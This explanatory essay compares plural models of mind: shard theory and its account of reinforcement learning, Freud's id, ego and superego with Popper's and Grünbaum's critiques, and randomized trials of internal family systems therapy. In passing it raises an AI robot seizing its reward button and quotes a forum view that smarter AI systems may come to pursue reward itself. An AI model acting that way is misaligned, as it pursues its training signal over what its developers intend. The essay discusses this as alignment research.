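# Plural models of the mind before shard theory: from Freud and Minsky to subagents

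## What plural models of mind claim, and what shard theory says

A plural model of mind explains the behaviour of one person or machine in terms of several parts that can pull in different directions. Philosophers, therapists, neuroscientists, economists and computer scientists have all built such models, and their names for the parts include agencies, modules, systems, interests and subagents. Shard theory, which two AI safety researchers proposed in 2022, is among the newest. Its parts, called shards, are learned influences on decisions, each active in some situations and inactive in others.

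A shopper on the way to the milk takes a longer route to avoid the sweets, knowing they would buy some if they stood in front of the shelf. If the shopper had a single fixed set of preferences, they would take the shorter route past the sweets whether or not they wanted them, and either buy some or leave them. The detour makes sense if the shopper foresees that their preferences at the shelf will differ from those at the door. A single set of preferences can also explain it if it includes a dislike of standing in front of sweets and resisting them. Some economists take this approach, but their version needs a second scale for how tempting each thing is, which already looks a little like a second part of the mind. David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) describes a harsher case, a drinker who alternates between binges and carefully avoiding the bar.

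The argument from conflict goes back at least to Plato. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul*, Socrates argues in Book 4 of the *Republic* that the same part of a thing cannot both want to drink and refuse to drink at the same time. A thirsty person who holds back must therefore have at least two parts, reason and appetite. Other conflicts lead him to add a third, spirit. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume could find no self that owned the parts, and described people as "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions".

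This kind of conflict suggests that there is more than one influence, but it doesn't show how many there are or what they are like. A theorist can easily add another part whenever a new conflict turns up.

### Reward, reinforcement and the world model

Shard theory takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. In the standard description, given in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), an agent (the learner) acts in an environment and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the total reward it receives over the long run. The reward is a number that the programmers arrange for the agent to receive when it does something they want. The nearest counterpart in a person is a signal in the brain, such as the one that occurs when sugar touches the tongue.

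Reinforcement is the change by which a reward makes the behaviour or thought that led to it more likely in similar contexts. The context includes a person's thoughts and memories as well as the external situation. Many things happen in the minute before a reward, so some process, called credit assignment, has to select which earlier steps to strengthen (or, after a penalty, to weaken). Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives the example of someone who goes out with friends after work and bites into a slice of pizza. The taste releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment picks out thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as thinking that seeing friends would be fun and that the shop is nearby, deciding to take out a wallet after ordering at the till, and deciding to bring the slice to the mouth when hungry. Each becomes more likely in similar situations.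 Credit assignment can be crude. Udell suggests that an infant's brain might strengthen whatever computations ran in the last thirty seconds but not just before that, which would also strengthen many random twitches.

None of the thoughts in that list is about reward. Turner departs from the textbook view by holding that reward shapes how an agent thinks but need not become the agent's goal. If a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the training strengthens the robot's routines for spotting, fetching and binning rubbish, but not any routine for getting the button pressed. The robot therefore has no obvious motive to seize the button, even once it has worked out what the button does. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward.

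Turner states several limits to the claim. If a person goes for pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the others that led to the pizza, and the person gradually comes to care about reward itself. Turner also guesses, in a footnote, that most people would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. That is hard to reconcile with the main argument unless pleasure and reward are quite different things, as Turner suspects they are. A note from 2023 restricts the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, a family of algorithms that adjust an agent's behaviour directly and do not plan ahead with a model of the environment.

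The remaining piece is a world model, a learned picture of how things are and what would follow from an action. Rewards come too rarely to teach a child what a shop is, so Udell supposes that the brain also does self-supervised learning, which needs no rewards. The brain guesses at something it is about to perceive, such as what lies at the edge of the visual field, then looks and corrects itself if the guess was wrong.

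### Shard theory in outline

Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), set out the theory in the essay *The shard theory of human values* in September 2022. The essay assumes that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out more or less random and learns most of its contents. It also assumes that the brain builds a world model through self-supervision, by learning to predict its own inputs, and that it learns by reinforcement from genetically specified reward circuits. The theory defines a value as a contextual influence on decisions, and a shard as a set of such influences that arose from similar past reinforcement and is most active in similar contexts. In an example from CHAI's summary of the essay, a friend's smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts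 that led to it, such as telling a joke or deciding to meet. This produces a "friendship-shard" that inclines the person to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

This makes the shopper's detour less odd. Most of the rewards that built the sweets shard came when sweets were in view, so the shard is much weaker at the door than at the shelf. The active influences at the door are those related to health or money, and they can determine the shopper's route.

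Pope and Turner had AI in mind as much as people. A forum wiki entry, *Shard Theory* (2026), places shards in "biological and artificial" neural networks and classifies the theory as research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The hope is that if values follow from the history of rewards in some regular way, developers could choose rewards that produce the values they want.

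### Four questions for any plural model

Plural models come from such different fields that they are hard to compare without asking the same questions about each. Four questions are enough for most purposes: what the parts are, how they form, what settles conflicts between them, and what observation would count against the model.

Shard theory is unusually permissive about what the parts are. Udell's smallest shard is a circuit that responds to a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field and sends the hand towards it, because such disks have turned out to be lollipops. The largest shards, in an adult, have rich world models and plan ahead. Only these deserve to be called subagents, which are parts that have their own goals and pursue them somewhat as separate agents would. The drawback of this permissiveness is that, at the end of 2022, nobody had a precise definition of a shard or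 a procedure for finding the shards in a given network.

Pope and Turner contribute most by explaining how the parts form. In their account, past reinforcement builds them step by step from smaller responses. Plato, by contrast, treats the basic attachments of reason, spirit and appetite largely as part of human nature.

Arbitration is whatever settles which part controls behaviour when parts conflict. Shard theorists usually describe active shards as bidding for plans, in ways shaped by reinforcement. Udell goes further and treats the large shards as negotiators. If someone turns down the best law school that admitted them because they fear its environment would feed their egotistical streak, then on this reading a coalition of shards has vetoed a future in which a rival shard would grow. The picture is suggestive, but it doesn't include a rule for adding up the bids or for how much weight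 each shard carries.

Shard theory would be worthless if it let anyone invent a shard to explain any act, but it does rule some things out. A shard should be active in contexts like those that shaped it, so the theory would have trouble explaining a craving for sweets that reliably rose at the sight of a blue wall in someone whose past had never connected the two. Udell also raises a difficulty: people get better over a lifetime at seeing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and with no fresh penalty, yet the simple inborn reward circuits should have no access to that kind of understanding. Udell accepts that puzzles like this might falsify the theory, and thinks it will probably not pan out.

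ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits well with what psychologists know about conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make learned values less local than shards are supposed to be. In the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one contributor calls shard theory a better theory of animals than of adult humans. The contributor thinks it describes current language models fairly well, but expects it not to fit more intelligent and reflective systems, which may come to pursue reward after all.

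### The homunculus problem

Plural models share an old weakness. If the parts are as clever as the whole mind, they need explaining as much as it does. Suppose someone explains the shopper's purchase by a sweet-lover inside the head, who notices the shelf, remembers the taste, and persuades the rest of the mind to buy. Noticing, remembering and persuading are things people do, and they were what needed explaining. Philosophers call such an inner person a homunculus, or "little man".

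The standard remedy is to make the parts stupider. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, recalls the version in *Brainstorms* (1978), which replaces the little man with a committee of specialists, each with a narrower job than the whole person. It then replaces each specialist with a committee of less clever ones, and so on until the members only have to pick the larger of two numbers and each "can be replaced by a machine". Figdor (2018), in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, spells out what this requires of an explanation. The parts must do something different from what the whole does, it must be simpler, and the process must continue until nothing intelligent remains.

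It is easy to divide the mind into parts without explaining anything. Around 2000, psychologists split the brain's "executive controller" into separate functions, such as switching between tasks, updating memory and inhibiting responses. Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014), in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, complain that this often replaced one homunculus with many. Saying that a person refrained from acting because of "response inhibition" only restates that they refrained.

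Verbruggen and colleagues explain how someone chooses between crisps and a carrot without assuming a chooser inside the mind. Evidence about what is on the table builds up in the perceptual system until it crosses a threshold, when the person registers the item. Evidence then builds up for each possible action, with some random noise, and the person performs whichever action reaches its threshold first. The parts in this model are running totals of evidence. This leaves open why the carrot's total rose faster, and they look for the answer in learning, preparation, and the rules the person has in mind.

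Figdor doubts that the fallacy is a fallacy. Planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of the atoms in them. Nobody thinks it is empty to say so, because physicists have equations that define rotation at any size. Mathematical models of learning and decision-making now do something similar for psychology, and researchers have applied the same model of reward learning to whole animals and to groups of neurons. This argument seems right, but it doesn't support the idea of a sweet-lover in the shopper's head, because nobody has written equations for one.

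Plato's readers still disagree about the same difficulty. Some hold that appetite is a primitive urge, while *Agency in Plato's Republic* defends an appetite that can reason about means and ends and form an idea of its own good, which makes it much more like a person. Shard theory includes parts of both kinds. The red-disk circuit is very simple, but Udell's large shards "scheme" against each other. Those shards are homunculi unless someone can show how simple circuits combine to form them, so the theory depends heavily on its account of how shards form.

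By 2008 Dennett had given up part of the committee picture, which suggests clear reporting lines and orderly cooperation. His reason, which bears on arbitration, was that he had come to believe brain cells compete for energy and influence, more like traders in a market.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for plural models varies a lot in strength. A therapist can nearly always find parts that fit what a patient says, because the therapist chooses the interpretation after hearing it. Randomized trials are stricter, but they test whether a therapy helps, and it can help even if the parts it refers to don't exist. Split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, offer more direct evidence of separate systems in one head, but there are few of them and their brains are not typical.

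Records of what people do in different situations can show how much behaviour depends on context, but not what causes the dependence. Controlled experiments get closer to causes if other laboratories can replicate the results, which can't be assumed in psychology. Formal models and working machines can show whether parts of a given kind, arranged in a given way, would produce the behaviour at all. For example, a robot that crosses a room without a central planner proves that crossing a room doesn't require one, but people might still have one.

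Much of the early case for shard theory is retrodiction, the explanation of facts that people already knew. Examples include the drinker who avoids the bar and the fact that most people stay away from heroin despite knowing how strongly it would reward them. Udell attributes the latter to their other values leading them to avoid a future that a drug shard would control. Retrodictions are weaker evidence than predictions because a theorist who knows the answer can fit the explanation to it. Udell also listed trained AI agents as a place to test predictions immediately. Researchers can choose every reward an AI agent receives, which they can't do with a toddler.

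## Freud's three-part mind and the limits of clinical interpretation

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, produced the best-known plural model of the mind in the twentieth century, and drew most of his evidence for it from conversations with patients. He had long held that a conscious ego kept unacceptable wishes down in the unconscious. Freud (1923) gave up that model in *The Ego and the Id*, partly because patients' associations would stop just as they came near painful material, without the patients knowing that they were avoiding anything. Freud called this resistance and attributed it to the ego. Since patients were unaware of it, he concluded that part of the ego must be unconscious too. The line between conscious and unconscious therefore no longer separated the two sides of the conflict, so Freud divided the mind differently.

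### The id, the ego and the superego

The id is present from birth. It contains the drives and whatever the ego has repressed, and it seeks pleasure regardless of circumstances. Freud held that it has no unified will, because a drive towards life and love struggles inside it with a drive towards death, so it is hardly a single agent.

The ego is the part of the id that has been changed by contact with the outside world through the senses. It tests ideas against reality, puts thought between a wish and an act, and controls movement. Freud compares the ego to a rider holding back a stronger horse, and adds that a rider who wants to stay on often has to go where the horse wants to go.

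The superego forms later in childhood, and Freud describes its formation mainly in boys. In the Oedipus complex, a small boy who is attached to his mother and models himself on his father comes to see his father as a rival and wants him out of the way. He has to give up this wish, and does so by internalizing his father's prohibition, which becomes his conscience. Teachers and other authorities add to it as he grows up. In 1923 Freud thought girls developed in a precisely analogous way, but he abandoned that view soon afterwards.

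Behind this story is a more general idea that is closer to shard theory. Freud had explained melancholia, a severe depression, by supposing that someone who loses a loved person sets that person up again inside the ego. By 1923 he had decided that this was common, and that a person's character is partly a deposit left by the attachments they have given up. Shard theory likewise treats character as a product of the past, but one formed by reinforcement. Genetics does not support Freud's further claim that experiences repeated over many generations pass into the id by heredity, so that a child forming a superego may be reviving the egos of its ancestors.

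Conflict between the parts appears as anxiety. Freud described the ego as serving three masters (the outside world, the id and the superego), and a threat from any of them makes it anxious. In 1923 he described anxiety as something the ego gives off as it retreats from a threat, but in *Inhibitions, Symptoms and Anxiety* (1926) he made it a signal, a small dose of fear that warns of danger and sets off a defence. The main defence is repression, which keeps a wish out of consciousness and away from action. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky later adapted repression for his own model of the mind. Other defences include reaction-formation, in which someone with violent impulses may become scrupulously gentle, and sublimation, in which the energy of a sexual wish may go into some other aim.

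Freud's account of how the mind settles its conflicts is vivid but imprecise. He writes of stronger and weaker forces but never measures them, so nobody could use the model to predict which side would win or which defence a person would adopt. He also describes the ego as mediating, flattering, and lying like a politician anxious to stay popular. This is the homunculus problem again, because the model explains a person's behaviour by a part that itself acts like a person.

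### How Freud inferred the parts from patients

Some patients got worse when the analyst praised their progress. Freud first took this for defiance, but defiance and the advantages people sometimes get from being ill didn't account for most of the resistance to recovery. He attributed the rest to a sense of guilt that was satisfied by suffering. The patient was unaware of this guilt and, in Freud's words, "does not feel guilty, he feels ill". Most of these patients believed instead that psychoanalysis was the wrong treatment for them, which Freud calls the more obvious explanation but doesn't accept. He could have learned something by seeing whether similar patients improved with a different treatment, or none, but he had no such comparison.

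He reasoned in the same way about guilt in different illnesses. Melancholic patients accept the harshest reproaches against themselves. In some obsessional patients the guilt is just as obvious, but they protest against it and want the doctor to agree that they are innocent. Freud argues that the melancholic has taken the hated person into the ego, where the superego attacks them, while the obsessional's offending impulses stay in the id, and the ego doesn't recognise them as its own. Hysterical patients may show no guilt at all, and Freud concludes that the ego has repressed the reproach. Each of these ingenious explanations might be right, but together they allow Freud to treat guilt that is admitted, rejected or not felt at all as evidence for the same superego.

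### Popper's drowning child

The philosopher Karl Popper criticised this kind of success. In *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudo-science, Popper (1962) recalls working in Vienna in 1919 with Alfred Adler, who had broken with Freud and explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper described a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

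Popper gave the example of one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can attribute the first act to repression, perhaps of part of the Oedipus complex, and the second to sublimation. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Popper couldn't think of any behaviour that would not fit both theories. Admirers of the theories took this as the best argument for them, but he came to see it as their weakness.

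Popper contrasted Freud and Adler with Einstein, whose theory of gravity implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place. Astronomers checked this during an eclipse in 1919. The prediction was risky because, without Einstein's theory, everyone would have expected a different result. Popper concluded that only risky predictions can confirm a theory, and that a good theory must rule out some possible results. By that standard, he thought the id, ego and superego had no better claim to be science than Homer's stories about Olympus. He still thought that much of what Freud and Adler had noticed was important and might one day find a place in a testable psychology.

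The example is slightly unfair to Freud. Repression and sublimation are different conditions, and if an analyst could establish beforehand which condition each man was in, the theory would rule out some outcomes. In Popper's story the analyst infers the condition from the act itself, so no act could contradict the diagnosis. Popper proposed roughly this remedy in a footnote, where he asked analysts to agree in advance on what they would accept as a refutation. He doubted that they ever had. He also wondered how far an analyst's expectations shape what the patient says. He quoted Freud, who conceded that suggestion might lie behind most of the dreams useful in an analysis but denied that this made the results less reliable.

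### Grünbaum's reply

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, agreed that the evidence for psychoanalysis was poor but thought that Popper had misidentified the problem. In the interview *Testing Freud* (Simply Charly, 2010), he called the theory "demonstrably falsifiable" and added that this is no great distinction, since the claim that the moon is made of green cheese is also falsifiable. He wanted to know whether good evidence supports the theory.

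Grünbaum's best example of a testable Freudian claim, which he repeated in a 1994 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, is that nobody develops paranoid delusions without repressed homosexuality. He pointed out that some openly and actively gay people are paranoid, and that some paranoid people feel persecuted only by the opposite sex, although the theory requires the original persecutor to be of their own sex. If these cases exist, the claim is false, which means it can be tested. Freud's general principle that people tend to forget what is disagreeable can also be tested. Defending it requires knowing how often people forget painful experiences compared with other ones, and Freud never collected the figures. He did have to acknowledge that some painful memories persist, including his own memory of being humiliated by his father.

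A more serious problem is how analysts gather their evidence. Grünbaum (1986), in *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, argues that the analyst's expectations tend to produce what patients say in treatment. An analyst who believes that a symptom comes from a buried childhood conflict asks about childhood, shows interest when a conflict comes up, and ends up with a patient who reports one. The patient may even feel better, but Grünbaum warns that the improvement might be a placebo effect, which would not be evidence that the interpretation was correct. He adds that the method would fall short even if patients were immune to suggestion, because a train of thought that leads from a symptom to a painful memory doesn't establish that the memory caused the symptom.

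The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended Freud with the case of an elderly man who fell asleep whenever stock market reports came on the radio. Nagel thought the only credible explanation was that the man was still troubled by his father's instruction, more than fifty years earlier, to listen to such reports. In the letters pages of The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum suggested boredom as an alternative. He also pointed out that a psychiatrist who knew nothing else about the man had already told him that the habit probably expressed difficult feelings about his father.

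Nagel replied that psychoanalysis extends the way people ordinarily understand each other, and draws support from the everyday success of that understanding. He has a point, since nobody runs a trial before concluding that a friend is angry because of an insult. But everyday explanations become less reliable as the supposed cause gets more remote and more surprising. By the 1990s, rival schools of analysts were tracing the same sorts of illness to sexual conflict, to early failures of the environment, or to the quality of a mother's care, and each school found its own explanation plausible, so plausibility was no basis for choosing between them. The same worry applies to any therapy that invites patients to look for parts of themselves.

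### What experiments kept

Grünbaum concluded that support for Freud's main doctrines would have to come from outside the consulting room. Some support has come from there, but mostly for Freud's broader ideas. In the 1994 letters, the psychoanalyst and psychologist Howard Shevrin cited hundreds of experiments in which people grasped the meaning of words or pictures shown too briefly or faintly to notice. Many of the researchers accepted unconscious perception and thinking but resisted Freud's stronger claim that motives and conflicts are unconscious too.

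Shevrin's own experiments tested the stronger claim. Analysts picked words that they thought related to the hidden cause of a patient's symptom, such as a phobia. The researchers then showed the patient these words both visibly and subliminally while recording the brain's responses. The responses grouped the words together only when the patient couldn't consciously see them. Shevrin took this as a sign that some defence begins to operate once the patient is conscious of the words. These responses are better evidence than a patient's agreement, because the patient can't easily produce them to please the analyst. However, the defence is still Shevrin's interpretation, and brains may process visible and subliminal words differently for reasons unrelated to defence.

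In *The Scientific Legacy of Sigmund Freud*, Drew Westen (1998) reviewed the research and found good support for several ideas descended from Freud's. Much thinking, feeling and motivation is unconscious. People can have opposed feelings at the same time, because the processes behind them run in parallel, and they often act on a compromise. Many lasting habits of personality begin in childhood. The list does not include the id, ego and superego or Freud's fixed sequence of childhood sexual stages. Westen complained that critics were still attacking Freud's theory of the 1920s, which most clinicians had already given up. The ideas that lasted were ones people could test without first accepting an analyst's reading of a case, and they do not specify how many parts a mind has.

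### Sunflowers, pigeons and shard theory

Popper's story is easy to retell with shards. One man drowns the child because past rewards built a shard for cruelty or revenge, and the other dies in the rescue because past rewards built a shard for protecting children. Pope and Turner saw the danger of a theory that could explain any behaviour, and their 2022 essay uses a made-up claim to show that shard theory can't. The claim is that people reliably become timid among tall sunflowers and are then easier to sell things to. Such a shard would form only if rewards had strengthened timid behaviour near sunflowers. Most people have at best some pleasant memories of looking at the flowers, so the theory gives no reason to expect the timidity.

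Shard theory rules out sunflowers making people timid for the same reason it rules out a blue wall setting off a craving. This is not a risky prediction in Popper's sense, because nobody expected sunflowers to have that effect in the first place. If a survey did find the effect, a shard theorist could easily invent an explanation that hardly anyone could check, such as that small children feel lost among plants taller than they are and find comfort in staying meek and close to an adult.

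Pope and Turner make a riskier claim about the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to carry on with something because of what one has already put into it. They conjecture that many such biases come from the way people learn, rather than being separate quirks that evolution installed. They admit that pigeons seem to make the same mistake, which looks like evidence against their view. The psychologists Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton had argued in 1999 that only adult humans really commit the fallacy, because they overextend a rule against waste that they learned from their culture and that pigeons have not learned.

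In an experiment by Navarro and Fantino (2005), pigeons pecked a key for food without knowing whether a trial would need ten pecks or many more. If ten pecks brought no food, the best course was to peck a second key, which ended the trial and started a new one. Every bird did this when the food key changed colour at that point, but three birds out of four kept pecking the food key when its colour stayed the same. *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, a preliminary study, links the pigeons' error to their training, in which harder work had brought more food. In a version with adult humans, who worked for clips from a favourite television programme, earlier rewards also affected how often people made the mistake.

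The pigeon results may therefore turn out to support shard theory. Someone who counts a result as a problem and later counts it as support can look a lot like Adler. But the experimenters controlled the birds' rewards and could see whether a different history changed the behaviour, whereas no analyst ever controlled a patient's childhood. The support is still rather general, since any psychologist who believes in reinforcement would expect an animal's training to affect its persistence, with or without shards.

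When a reader of the essay asked for falsifiable predictions, Turner replied that the best way to refute the theory is to disprove its assumptions. It would fail if the brain did not learn by reinforcement, and it would probably leave most of human values unexplained if evolution had built the mind out of specialised modules. Turner acknowledged that the theory as a whole is hard to test, because a person's shards depend sensitively on past rewards and on what the person believed at the time, so almost any arrangement of values is possible given a suitable history. He didn't count this against the theory, given how much people's values vary.

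The reply answers the charge that nothing could refute shard theory. It does less to show that the theory is true, because many rival accounts also assume that the brain learns by reinforcement, and confirming a shared assumption favours none of them. When explaining adults, shard theorists can appeal to a hidden history of reinforcement about as conveniently as Freud appealed to repression. Even a complete diary of someone's life wouldn't be enough to check such an explanation, because nobody has a full list of what the brain's inborn circuits reward or knows which of the thoughts before a reward get strengthened. Like Freud's cases, Pope and Turner's everyday examples therefore explain human behaviour after the fact.

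Shard theorists can avoid this problem more easily than Freud could, because experimenters can control rewards but can't induce an Oedipus complex. In a fair test, researchers would give groups of people or animals different reward histories, state beforehand in which new situations the groups should behave differently, and specify what result would count as failure.

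## Internal family systems therapy and its clinical trials

Internal family systems therapy (IFS) is newer than Freud's psychoanalysis but also works with parts of the mind. Researchers have compared IFS patients with similar people who had a different treatment or none, which Freud never did with his own patients. Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, counted 45,764 therapists on one American directory who mentioned using IFS.

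The founder of IFS, Richard Schwartz, trained as a family therapist, learning to treat patients' troubles by changing relationships in their families. *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet’s New Favorite Therapy* (McAllen, 2025) describes how he tried around 1981 to show that this approach could cure young people with bulimia. It didn't work as he had hoped, so he asked the patients why. They told him that when something bad happened, an inner critic attacked a part of them that felt worthless, empty and lonely. This felt so dreadful that a binge came to the rescue. Schwartz thought at first that he had found many cases of multiple personality disorder, but then he noticed that he had parts too.

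### Exiles, protectors and the Self

IFS therapists call the part that feels worthless and lonely an exile. Exiles are hidden parts that carry "burdens", the extreme beliefs and emotions left by a trauma or by an injury to a close relationship. According to Schwartz, burdens can come from events ranging from physical abuse to humiliation at school.

The other parts are protectors, which are either managers or firefighters. Managers try to stop the exile's pain from coming up, for instance by overachieving or by letting nobody get close. Firefighters act once something has set the exile off, and use whatever dulls the pain, such as a binge. The critic is usually a manager. On the IFS account, it scolds the person into behaving acceptably so that other people will have no reason to shame them. In the bulimic patients, though, the critic's attacks set off the feeling that a manager is supposed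 to keep away, so a protector can make things worse despite its good intentions.

IFS also holds that everyone has a Self, a core awareness distinct from the parts, with qualities such as compassion, curiosity, confidence and courage. When parts conflict, the Self is supposed to listen to each of them and bring them into harmony. The Self is a much kinder arbiter than Freud's harassed ego, but it runs into the homunculus problem, because a wise and compassionate Self that can settle any quarrel is about as hard to explain as a wise and compassionate person.

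Schwartz means the parts literally. McAllen quotes his book *No Bad Parts*, where he writes that they "are not imaginary products or symbols of your psyche". In an interview with Kseib (2021), *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'*, he says that people are born with their parts, some of them dormant, and that all of them start out with valuable qualities. Trauma then forces them into harmful roles. So IFS explains how the roles form but hardly explains how the parts themselves do, whereas shard theory says that the influences themselves are learned.

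Researchers who test the therapy tend to describe it more cautiously. *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress* (Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues, 2026) calls parts "self-organizing patterns" conditioned by a person's upbringing and culture, and compares them with self-schemas, the beliefs people hold about themselves. This claim is weaker than Schwartz's and much closer to shard theory. The same is true of a 2019 attempt by Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI safety, to rebuild the model from simple mechanisms.

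### What happens in a session

*Breaking down to not break down* (Hlavinka, 2024) describes Nicole Zupich, a data scientist who found it hard to say no to colleagues and had developed a habit of pleasing people. Hlavinka links such habits to a fear of authority figures that can follow childhood trauma.

An IFS therapist would begin with any small sign of the people-pleasing habit, perhaps a tight chest when a senior colleague asks for a favour, and treat it as the work of a part. The client notices where the feeling sits in the body, and the therapist asks how the client feels towards the part. If the answer is "I'm sick of it", the therapist takes this to be a second part speaking and turns to that one. This continues until the client feels some curiosity or compassion, which IFS takes as the sign that the Self is present. This step is called unblending. The client now sees the people-pleaser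 as one part among several, with its own reasons, and can ask what it fears would happen if it stopped. It might "answer" that someone in charge would get angry.

The next step, unburdening, deals with the exile the people-pleaser has been protecting. The client imagines the painful memory at a pace they control. According to Wikipedia's *Internal Family Systems Model*, the client then brings the exile out of the past situation and helps it let go of its burdens. The protector can then take on a milder role. A people-pleaser, for example, might stay considerate but stop agreeing to everything.

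When the journalist McAllen admitted to being sceptical of IFS, Schwartz asked McAllen to find the sceptical part in the body, and McAllen suggested the left abdomen. Schwartz spoke to the abdomen, then told McAllen to wait for its answer and not to think. No answer came, and McAllen only had thoughts such as whether Schwartz was waiting for something profound. An IFS therapist could say that the sceptical part was refusing to step aside, but could say the same whenever the method failed.

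### The trials

The first randomized trial tested IFS on people with rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. Shadick, Sowell and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of an Internal Family Systems-based Psychotherapeutic Intervention*, assigned 39 patients to IFS and 40 to a comparison group that received educational material about the disease. The IFS patients reported less pain and better physical function. A year after treatment, they still showed improvement in self-rated joint pain, self-compassion and symptoms of depression, but not in anxiety. These are respectable results for a small trial, but the IFS patients also had months of company and attention that the comparison group did not, so any decent therapy might have done as well. Schwartz also co-wrote the paper.

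A trial on depression made a fairer comparison. Haddock and colleagues (2017), in *The Efficacy of Internal Family Systems Therapy in the Treatment of Depression*, randomly assigned 37 college women to IFS or to established talking treatments, either cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits, or interpersonal psychotherapy. Depression declined in both groups, with no significant difference between them. McAllen points out that the study excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts, a past suicide attempt, an eating disorder or symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which rules out many seriously depressed people.

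IFS is now best known as a treatment for PTSD, but the early studies of its use for PTSD had no comparison group. Hodgdon and colleagues (2021) gave 16 weeks of individual IFS to 17 adults who had lived through several kinds of childhood trauma, and nearly all of those assessed a month afterwards no longer met the criteria for PTSD. A team at Cambridge Health Alliance, near Boston, then developed an online group programme called PARTS. In its first pilot, with 15 patients, symptoms had fallen by 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) by the end of treatment and by 0.9 two months later. *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* (Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues, 2025) tested a version for people who also had drug or alcohol problems. Ten patients started and seven finished. PTSD scores fell by 1.7 points a week on an 80-point scale,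 or about 20 points over the programme.

These are large changes, but people tend to seek help when they are at their worst, and many would have improved somewhat anyway. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, jokes in *Book Review* (2024) that there is always some hot new therapy "rocking those first few small studies".

In *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, published in January 2026, Joss, Comeau and colleagues assigned 30 patients with PTSD to PARTS and 30 to a programme called Nature-Based Stress Reduction for Trauma Survivors. Both groups had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones, and clinicians assessed their symptoms by interview. PTSD fell significantly in both groups, with no significant difference between them, which shows why a comparison group matters. The PARTS patients did attend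 more sessions and like them better, which is useful because trauma treatments often have high dropout rates. The IFS Institute, Schwartz's training company, highlighted this advantage in its announcement, *New Research Milestone*. It disclosed that its non-profit partner had paid for the trial, but said the researchers worked independently.

The result doesn't prove that the two treatments are equally good. A trial with 30 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which would be a very large advantage for one active therapy over another. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need about 400 people in each group. No group went untreated, so the trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from treatment. But because a nature-based programme produced a significant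 improvement too, nobody can credit the improvements in the earlier pilots to the special features of IFS.

In their November 2026 study, Ally and colleagues examined how PARTS might help. Thirty patients enrolled and 24 finished. The researchers combined questionnaire scores into two measures, one of self-compassion and the ability to step back from one's thoughts, and the other of self-critical brooding and trouble managing emotions. Over the programme, the first rose by 1.2 standard deviations and the second fell by about one. PTSD symptoms fell by 0.63 standard deviations, or roughly nine points on the 80-point scale, which is near the bottom of the range that counts as a real improvement. They tended to fall more in patients whose self-compassion rose more.

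This fits the IFS account, but the study had no control group and measured everything at the same two times, so people may have become kinder to themselves because they felt better. Patients who started with worse PTSD also gained less in compassion, yet their PTSD symptoms fell no less than other patients' did, which counts somewhat against the idea that compassion causes the recovery. The researchers suggest that highly traumatised people may find it hard to report good qualities in themselves, or may need longer than 16 weeks.

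### Why a therapy can work without its parts being real

Schwartz explains the arthritis results in a passage that McAllen quotes. He says that the patients, mostly women who had spent their lives caring for others, questioned the pain in their joints, and that the parts using the pain replied, "We're going to cripple you so you can't keep doing this". McAllen thinks this comes close to blaming the patients for an immune disease. A simpler explanation is that a woman who has never been in therapy may well start resting more and feel less miserable when she is asked every week what she needs, whether or not any part of her was using the pain to protest.

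Other therapies use similar dialogues but have quite different theories. In chairwork, a client moves between chairs and speaks for a different side of a conflict in each. *Experiential therapies including Chairwork* (Ottingerová, Halamová and Szitás, 2026) reviewed 22 randomized trials of treatments that include chairwork and found small to large benefits. The chairwork was usually only part of a larger treatment, so it is hard to say how much it contributed. Schema therapists take the voices in the chairs to be "modes", or patterns of emotion, thought and behaviour. Some cognitive therapists use one chair for the evidence in favour of a belief and another for the evidence against it, and neither chair stands for an agent within the mind. If the dialogue helps in all these cases, its success can't be evidence for any one of the theories.

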